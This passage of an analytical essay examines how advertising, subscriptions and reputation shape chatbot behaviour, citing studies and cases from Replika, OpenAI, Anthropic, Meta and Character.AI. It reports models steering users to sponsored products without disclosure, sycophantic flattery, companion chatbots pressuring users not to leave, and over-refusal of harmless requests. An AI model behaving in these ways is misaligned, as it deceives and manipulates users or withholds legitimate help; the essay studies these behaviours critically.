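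Hitzig is concerned about advertising in ChatGPT because users have already told it about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. She does not think advertising is wrong in itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Advertisers can learn a good deal about people from their searches and clicks, but seldom as much as these conversations reveal.

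Her argument is a forecast, and the analogy with Facebook can't prove it. Facebook depended on advertising for most of its income, while OpenAI also has subscriptions and business customers. But she had worked at OpenAI, and she predicted that it would behave well in the first year, so good behaviour in that year does little to refute her. She also suggested that OpenAI's principles might already be eroding in pursuit of engagement. The GPT-4o episode gives that some support, though advertising can't have caused it.

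### When the answer itself does the selling

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if a company let advertising into its chatbot's answers. They had 23 language models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site, with a system prompt that suggested, but did not require, favouring sponsoring airlines. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

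Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). They rarely lied about the flights, but they often didn't mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so 98% of the time. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor's predatory loan to relevant users 71% of the time.

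Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, and largely confirmed it. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time if the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero. This helps users who know to ask for a table. But when the system prompt told the two OpenAI models to promote payday lenders, they did so in all 200 conversations with a user in financial trouble. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of a lender as promotion, and estimated from 30 replies that the resulting error was below 2%. That sample is too small to establish so low a rate, though no plausible error would change the result much.

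Neither experiment involved real customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored" and assigned people to different ways of shopping.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
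|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone had little effect, but persuasion had a very large one, and labelling it did not reduce the effect by a statistically significant amount. It is less clear that anyone was worse off. When offered a dollar in exchange for the book, people who had used the persuasive chatbot kept their choice about as often as the others. The share who kept it fell by about five percentage points when they learned about the promotion. The stakes were also low, and people might be more careful when choosing a mortgage.

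ChatGPT's advertisements sit below the answer, so they are closer to the neutral placement than to the persuasive chatbot. The experiment is therefore fairly reassuring about the present format, but much less so about the incentive, because the gap between 27% and 61% roughly measures what a company gives up by keeping its answers independent. Users might not notice a drop in quality if a company put advertisements into its answers, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a model to do this lowered its scores on certain standard tests by only about 2%.

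All these researchers told the models to sell, and the models mostly did. El and Zou's experiment went further by training models on sales, which usually increased misrepresentation a little, but its customers were simulated. Nobody has shown that advertising income has led a company to alter a consumer chatbot's answers. For now, that part of the case against advertising rests on companies' incentives and on good evidence that the method would work if a company used it.

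### Anthropic's pledge

In *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising. It gave the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore possible causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertising might also consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic argued that even separate, labelled advertisements would give the company a reason to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be short. It added that developers do not yet understand well how the goals they set affect a model's behaviour, and that advertising tends to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it.

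These reasons are sensible, but they also suit Anthropic's business. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions, so the pledge costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, which has over a billion weekly users. The pledge also sets Claude apart from ChatGPT, its best-known rival, in the same month that ChatGPT began to carry advertisements. Constellation Research saw the announcement as a sign that the two companies' strategies were diverging, with Anthropic concentrating on business use.

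The argument about engagement also applies, less strongly, to Anthropic's own subscriptions, because a subscriber who stops coming back will eventually cancel. Anthropic also hopes to have Claude handle purchases for users from start to finish. The pledge requires the user to initiate any dealings with third parties, but it does not mention commissions, which could recreate the conflict that Wu and colleagues tested. Anthropic also left open the possibility of revisiting the policy, promising to be "transparent about our reasons" if it needs to do so. Salvi and colleagues pointed out that some companies now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

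### Whom a business customer protects

Businesses that build on a chatbot have good reason to want it accurate and inoffensive. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its customer-service chatbot had invented, a case that Wu and colleagues cite. A chatbot developer that sells mainly to businesses can lose a contract over one embarrassing reply, which should make it cautious. Advertisers exert a similar pressure. In October, OpenAI said in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that it was developing new ways to assess "brand suitability", which suggests that advertisers care what their brands appear next to.

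But a business customer protects its own interests, which aren't always the user's. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the business customer was a flight-booking site that asked the model to push the expensive ticket. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so a model that developers find reliable may give advice that serves users less well.

The claim that business customers make consumer chatbots safer is plausible, but it also rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. The documented decisions at OpenAI, xAI and Meta were mainly about members of the public, and a company can sell businesses a stricter version of the same model.

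### Replika and paid intimacy

Companion apps can sell the very behaviour that worries critics. Replika, made by the American company Luka, lets people create a chatbot friend. For about $70 a year, users could make it a romantic partner, and erotic role play became one of the attractions of paying. Reuters reported in March 2023 that 250,000 of the app's two million users were subscribers. Someone who pays for a partner has a strong reason to renew while the attachment lasts, so the company gains from deepening it.

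Luka's companion app, Replika, ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020, but the two companies stopped working together after OpenAI banned adult content in 2021. OpenAI could be strict because one companion app mattered little to its income. The same rule would have removed part of what Luka's subscribers were paying for, and Luka carried on with other models. OpenAI later planned an adult mode for ChatGPT but shelved it.

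In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role play from Replika. In the same month Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Many users were distraught and described partners who had turned cold overnight. Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before 1 February, but not for newcomers. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged that the sudden change had hurt users.

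Replika is the clearest case here of paying customers changing what a live chatbot would say. Luka's motive is less certain. It may have feared cancellations, or it may have concluded that taking away someone's partner without warning was cruel, and it has not published figures on how many subscribers left. The compromise fits a mixture of the two, because a company interested only in sales would have offered erotic role play to new customers as well. Luka presumably did not think the feature simply unsafe, since it restored it to the people most attached to it.

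## Do users reward sycophancy and emotional pressure?

Replika's subscribers knew what they were paying for, but sycophancy is harder to sell openly because few people ask for an adviser who misleads them with flattery. Critics assume that users still rate flattering chatbots highly and return to them, and that companies respond by supplying more flattery. Recent experiments support part of this. People tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that is neutral or critical. But when researchers made an already sycophantic chatbot even more sycophantic, people liked it slightly less.

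### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Much of the evidence for the critics' view comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They compared 11 language models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases in which the community had decided that the poster had. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

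Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of such support. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those with the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, reaching 62% and 28%.

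In the live chats, people also rated the supportive chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality and their willingness to use it again for similar questions 13% higher. The 13% is a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and nobody tracked whether participants actually came back.

Participants did not seem to notice the bias. They described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the critical one. The replies swayed people's judgement of the dispute just as much when they were less friendly, or when people were told that they came from an AI. A company could therefore make its chatbot less gushing without removing most of this effect.

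However, the live experiment compared two extremes. According to a preprint of the same name (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The first endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, but no company would sell a chatbot like the second. People's preference for the first may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned as much as a liking for flattery.

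The same design makes the effect on judgement harder to interpret. The participants' own quarrels were chosen to be ambiguous, so the critical chatbot may have made some people feel guiltier than they should have. This is less of a problem in the imagined disputes, where outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and explained that people often took neutral replies as support.

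In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and to pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected from random picking. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

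This is better evidence that affirmation itself attracts people. But the researchers used a second model to strip validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which may have made it colder than a typical commercial product. And 45.4% of people chose one of the other two, so there is also a sizeable market for candour.

### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

Many critics fear that a sycophantic adviser will push people further in the direction they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this on about 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, most of them standard economics problems. The decisions included investing money, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much to give a stranger.

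Each participant faced ten of the problems and first said which way they were leaning on each. They then made some of their choices without help and others after chatting for up to four minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary version of the chatbot was prompted to imitate products like ChatGPT, and it was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments favoured the user's leaning.

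Such advice narrowed the gap between people who leaned one way and those who leaned the other. If it drove people to extremes, the gap should have widened. The two groups' choices were on average 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat and 0.81 apart after one, a reduction of about a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 problems, and the reduction was no smaller for moral or subjective questions. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

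People who feel differently about giving money to strangers have no reason to agree, so a narrower gap between them isn't necessarily a better result. But on the problems that had correct answers, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. So a chatbot can favour the user's side and still supply enough facts and counterarguments to help.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. A simplified version of their model is:

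change in the user's view = information in the advice + slant towards the user − slant the user expects

If the chatbot is as sycophantic as the user expects, the last two terms cancel out and only the information counts. If it is more sycophantic than the user expects, some of the slant influences the user. The researchers also tested a version instructed to help people feel confident about their leaning, which raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%. With this version the gap was 1.00, statistically indistinguishable from having no chat, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit but did not drive people to extremes.

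The explanation also fits the finding that the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least once a week. They may have learned how much to discount. But frequent users differ from other people in many ways, and the researchers developed the explanation to fit their findings, so it is plausible but not yet established.

### Does more flattery sell?

After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how useful and enjoyable it had been, and whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later problem. A random 1% of participants actually got the chatbot they chose, which gave everyone some reason to answer honestly.

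The more sycophantic version did worse on all three questions. On five-point scales, it scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. About 65% of people overall wanted to keep their chatbot, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. All three differences are tiny, and the last is only weakly significant, but they fit poorly with the view that extra flattery reliably wins customers.

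The choice of model mattered more. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o. The protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o might suggest the opposite, though people who want help with a tax estimate are not looking for companionship.

To see what companies supply, Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the main models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as slanted as the deliberately sycophantic version, and about three quarters were less slanted than the ordinary one. Since 2024 the average slant has fallen by a statistically insignificant 0.24 percentage points a year, so models show no sign of becoming more sycophantic by this measure.

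That is reassuring, within limits. Apart from some replies collected from ChatGPT itself, the researchers reached the models through the companies' developer interfaces and used their own system prompt. A consumer chatbot may behave differently with its maker's prompt and a memory of past conversations. The researchers also rated only first replies to questions about economic decisions, not replies late in a long conversation about something personal, such as a marriage. A comparison of models available in 2026 would also leave out a version like HH, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

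### Why these results are compatible

The experiments tested different parts of the range from harsh criticism to heavy flattery.

| Experiment | Less sycophantic version | More sycophantic version | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemns the user's actions | Approves of them about as often as commercial models do | More sycophantic |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, or challenges the user | Affirms the user's views | More sycophantic |
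| Conlon and Schwardmann | About as sycophantic as commercial models | Builds the user's confidence in their leaning | Less sycophantic, by a little |

These results suggest that people like chatbots more as they become more sycophantic up to a point, after which their liking levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already be near the level people like best. If so, the lack of a rising trend does not rule out commercial pressure. A company at that level has nothing to gain from more flattery and may lose users if it cuts back, so the market could keep sycophancy roughly where it is even if less would be better for users.

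The peak probably also depends on the subject. In a quarrel with a friend, people's self-respect is at stake, and they may never find out whether the advice was good. In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's problems, participants could earn money by choosing well, which gave them a reason to value information over comfort. The two studies also measured different things, and someone can feel vindicated after a chat and still choose sensibly. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they felt and what they intended to do, while Conlon and Schwardmann recorded actual choices.

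The higher return rate of OpenAI's HH version does not refute this. The engineers had also tried to improve its science and coding, so people may have returned for reasons other than flattery.

People like some aspects of sycophancy more than others. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations with a chatbot and rate it. Their answers fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation. People who saw more excitement tended to think better of the chatbot, while those who saw more obsequiousness tended to think worse of it. Results for uncritical agreement were mixed.

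In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT from the second half of 2025, along with their comments. Replies that opened with praise irritated many users, and one wanted ChatGPT to "just answer the damn question directly". Others, often people who were isolated or coping with trauma, sought out affirmation and said it helped them. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample can't show how common either attitude is.

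A company that listened to such complaints might make its chatbot less annoying by removing the compliments, while still letting it tell people they were right about their quarrels.

### Making it harder to say goodbye

Besides making a conversation pleasant through sycophancy, a chatbot can prolong it by making it awkward to leave, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play a person who chatted briefly with a companion chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, the chatbots answered 37.4% of goodbyes with some kind of emotional pressure, with rates ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 31% at Replika and 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

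The audit does not establish that the companies intended this. Character.ai, for example, offers user-created characters, and a chatbot playing a needy one may cling even if no one at the company asked for it. xAI's instructions for its companions are stronger evidence of intent, because someone at the company wrote them.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

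| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
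| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five messages kept people longer. The most effective one added 82 seconds, which sounds less dramatic than the paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. But an app that used such a message at the end of every conversation would add a good deal to its total usage.

In a follow-up with 1,160 participants, the hint about one more thing made people more curious but had no significant effect on how much they expected to enjoy continuing. Some of the other messages kept people chatting partly by making them angry enough to argue. Guilt had no measurable role in this, perhaps because participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

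The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. A company that measured success by messages or minutes would have counted all of this as engagement.

Whether the market rewards such tactics depends on which ones a company uses. Possessive and needy messages kept people chatting for less than an extra minute and made them much more inclined to quit. Messages hinting at one more thing to say held people longest and did not significantly raise their intention to quit, so a company that tests for usage is most likely to keep this tactic. OpenAI nevertheless cut back on similar teasers in ChatGPT. De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone returned the next day, so the effect on retention is unknown.

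### What happens over several weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be about to do something unwise, because uncritical support could do the most harm there.

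People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people who used the other two chatbots. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their contact with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent about as much time with others as before and felt no less understood by them. The statistical analysis suggested that they found human company disappointing by comparison, because the chatbot now made them feel almost as well understood with far less effort.

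A difference of 0.19 points is small, and satisfaction was one of the study's exploratory measures, so another team should try to replicate the result. The design is strong, though, because the study assigned chatbots to participants at random. The study is the best evidence so far that people can keep liking a sycophantic chatbot while it makes another part of their lives slightly worse.

The month-long study by OpenAI and MIT is weaker on this point, although it covered a real product. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Their average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. Heavy users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on ChatGPT, even after adjusting for their starting scores.

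Even with that adjustment, the correlation cannot show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to spend. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. The study also did not vary sycophancy, and it had no group without a chatbot, so it can't establish whether participants would have been better or worse off without one.

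Longer use of a chatbot is not by itself evidence of harm. Participants in the study who had an expressive voice version used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, but at the same level of use they were less lonely and less dependent than the text group. This result calls for caution because the voice itself affected how long people talked, so comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment.

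### Use, liking and benefit

Companies often treat usage as a sign that people like a product, and liking as a sign that the product is good for them, but either inference can be wrong. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, participants stayed in the chat longer without enjoying it more. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot but became a little less content with their friends. Usage, liking and benefit can also go together, as when Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave people advice that they found useful and that improved their answers.

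People may also use a chatbot because they have nothing better. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who relied on chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them for several months. Many knew about the risks of dependence and one-sided validation but kept using chatbots because therapy was too expensive or they did not want to burden their friends. One had turned down therapy at $200 and then a cheaper offer. Eighteen people cannot represent all users, but their accounts show why a high return rate may reflect the price of therapy more than the quality of a chatbot.

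An average can also conceal serious harm to a few people. Suppose a sycophantic update improves well-being by 0.05 standard deviations for 98% of users and lowers it by a full standard deviation for the other 2%. The average change is

0.98 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 1 = +0.029

so an experiment that compared averages would favour the update.

Rarer harms may not appear in an experiment at all. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 341 people in each group. If one user in 1,000 is prone to delusions that a sycophantic chatbot would reinforce, a group of that size has a 71% chance of including no such users. At the same rate, ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users would include at least a million of them.

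Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effects in participants with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone could be susceptible. That is probably right for modest effects, such as feeling too sure of oneself after a quarrel. But the participants were mostly ordinary volunteers recruited online, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid causing distress, so the results provide little evidence about people who are suicidal or losing touch with reality.

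Such people may also affect a company's figures more than their numbers suggest. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. If a company tries to increase total time spent, someone who talks to its chatbot for three hours a day influences the result as much as 36 people who each use it for five minutes.

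## When does reputation push companies to tighten limits, and when to loosen them?

A few terrible conversations can ruin a company's reputation, even if a few very heavy users are raising its usage figures. A company worried about its reputation may therefore restrict a popular feature or never launch it. But users and politicians also criticize chatbots for being prudish, preachy or politically slanted, and a company can respond by loosening its limits. OpenAI faced both pressures when it planned to let ChatGPT write erotica.

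### From temptation to promise

In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) recorded that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first version in May 2024. The Spec still banned erotica outside settings such as art, science and news. In its worked example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model writes one that stops short of explicit detail. The ban was a system rule, so OpenAI could lift it for adults and keep it for everyone else.

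In August 2025 Sam Altman presented restraint as a virtue, telling the video journalist Cleo Abram he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He said the company could do many things to "juice growth or revenue" that would conflict with its long-term goal, and that it was sometimes tempted. In mid-September OpenAI promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*). On 14 October Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December.

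Altman's public reason for allowing erotica was that OpenAI had been too strict. In a post reproduced in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, he wrote that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many others. There were commercial reasons too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had also suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) noted that the announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University, told Fortune (2025) that erotic content would bring OpenAI "quick money".

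The demand began before the reported fall in use, so OpenAI probably didn't invent the idea to reverse that fall, though the fall might explain the timing. Altman published the post without warning his staff, just hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being and AI.

### What stood in the way

The council met the company in January 2026 and unanimously opposed the plan. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the council's eight members warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead. Its own employees worried about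 compulsive use, about users moving towards more extreme material, and about chats replacing real relationships. By then, OpenAI planned to allow only written erotica.

Age was the most measurable problem. The Journal reported that OpenAI's age prediction at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them, though not all would have asked for erotica. The Financial Times reported an error rate of about 10%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), but that figure may include adults mistaken for minors. OpenAI replied that its system performed in line with industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof.

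A stricter threshold would let fewer minors through but restrict more adults. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, of whom perhaps 800 million were adults, so mistaking even 5% of those adults for minors would have restricted 40 million people.

OpenAI could instead have required everyone who wanted erotica to prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, as it already let adults do when they were mistaken for minors. Many people would understandably have refused, because such a check could link their identity to their sexual interests. But it would have fitted Altman's phrase "verified adults" better than a guess based on account history. Age prediction was therefore a serious obstacle to the easily accessible adult mode that OpenAI wanted, but a smaller obstacle to a version with strict checks.

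The model's output was harder to fix by changing the rules about who could use the model. OpenAI had trained its models for years to avoid sexual material. When engineers used training data that included it, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which the engineers had trouble filtering out. A little-known company can accept occasional failures of this kind, but a few screenshots could have caused a scandal for OpenAI.

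Investors saw little reason to take that risk. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some had asked why OpenAI would endanger its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". A rough calculation supports them. OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers in March 2026. If adult mode had increased that number by 1%, and each new subscriber had paid $20 a month, then

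500,000 × $20 × 12 = $120 million a year

which is 0.6% of OpenAI's revenue at the rate it had reached by the end of 2025, about $20 billion a year. Even a 5% increase would have added only 3%. These percentages are guesses, and adult mode might also have stopped existing subscribers from leaving. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, it wanted more business customers, and it had just listed lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business in a financial document for investors.

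### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

One of the plan's critics had lost her job by then. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in early January after a leave of absence. The Journal reported that she had criticised adult mode, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. People familiar with the matter told the Journal, in an article that The Currency carried, that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague.

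Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised while working there. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI lost a senior critic of adult mode in the same month that its council objected. That timing isn't proof of retaliation, natural as the suspicion is, because people who object to a plan can also be dismissed for unrelated reasons.

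### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had already moved the launch of adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. On 9 March it postponed the launch again. It said in a statement quoted by Futurism that it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, but that it still believed in "treating adults like adults". The Journal's report on the council's objections appeared about a week later. On 26 March the company confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely because it wanted to do long-term research first on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment (AFP, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

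OpenAI carried on with adult mode for two months after hearing the council's advice, so the advice alone can't have stopped it. The advice may have had more influence once the public could read about it. The scandal over sexualised images from xAI's Grok had also alarmed investors, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), so it may have done more to restrain OpenAI than the company's own experts did.

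OpenAI may also have cut adult mode for ordinary business reasons. In the same week, it closed its video app Sora and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT, and neither had anything to do with sex. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he would look at the decision first as "a pure business decision". He also thought it was a bad time to frighten investors with legal and political uncertainty, so his explanation includes reputation. Most plausibly, OpenAI was cutting projects anyway, and adult mode was easy to cut because it offered a modest return and an unusually large risk of embarrassment. Nobody has published the internal discussion that would confirm this.

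Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that, as of early September, OpenAI's plan for an adult content option in ChatGPT still had no launch date and the chatbot continued to restrict erotic content. OpenAI has not renounced the idea.

### Character.AI and Meta act after exposure

OpenAI stopped before anyone could use the feature. Character.AI and Meta had already opened their characters to teenagers, and they took much longer to restrict them.

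An early public warning about companion apps came in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, alleging that its product had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. The company announced new protections almost immediately, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide hotline. In December 2024, after families in Texas also sued, it introduced a separate model for teenagers.

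Character.AI did not end open-ended chat for minors until 25 November 2025, 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit. In the four weeks before that, it limited them to two hours a day and then lowered the limit. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and accepted that open-ended chat might harm teenagers even if its content filters worked perfectly. Ending it was a more fundamental change than adding another filter, because it removed the main thing young users came for. But the company had said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so the commercial cost was bearable.

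The first known warning at Meta came from inside the company, in a January 2024 email from Ravi Sinha objecting to romantic characters under 18. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the Journal's testing contrived but tightened some controls. In August Reuters revealed the company's permissive risk standards. About two weeks later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers, and would limit which characters they could use. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls, though they could still use the ordinary Meta AI assistant.

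| Product | Early warning | Public exposure | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors | February 2023, about a similar app | October 2024 | November 2025 |
| Meta's AI characters for teenagers | January 2024, internal | April and August 2025 | January 2026 |
| ChatGPT's adult mode | October 2025, public criticism | March 2026 | March 2026, before launch |

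Meta suspended teenagers' access two years after Sinha's email, but only nine months after the first press report. This is some evidence that publicity moved the company when private advice had not. However, legal pressure could also explain the timing. Meta was days away from a trial in New Mexico when it announced the suspension. Character.AI announced its ban a day after two US senators introduced a bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors, and about two weeks after California adopted a law on such products. Scandals often lead to lawsuits and legislation, and a company that responds to all of them at once may not know which mattered most.

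### Complaints about refusals and preaching

Companies can also embarrass themselves by refusing too much. Meta's false refusals once exceeded 20% in samples of real traffic, so the problem users noticed was real. OpenAI's Model Spec also treats refusing to explain what physically happens during sex as a violation, because the question is medical and not a request for erotica.

Google had a particularly public failure of this kind in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot generated images of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. Critics accused Google of putting diversity before historical fact. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for cases where that was plainly wrong. It also admitted that the model had become more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless requests. The company responded by stopping Gemini from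 generating any images of people, even harmless ones, and did not begin to restore the feature until late August.

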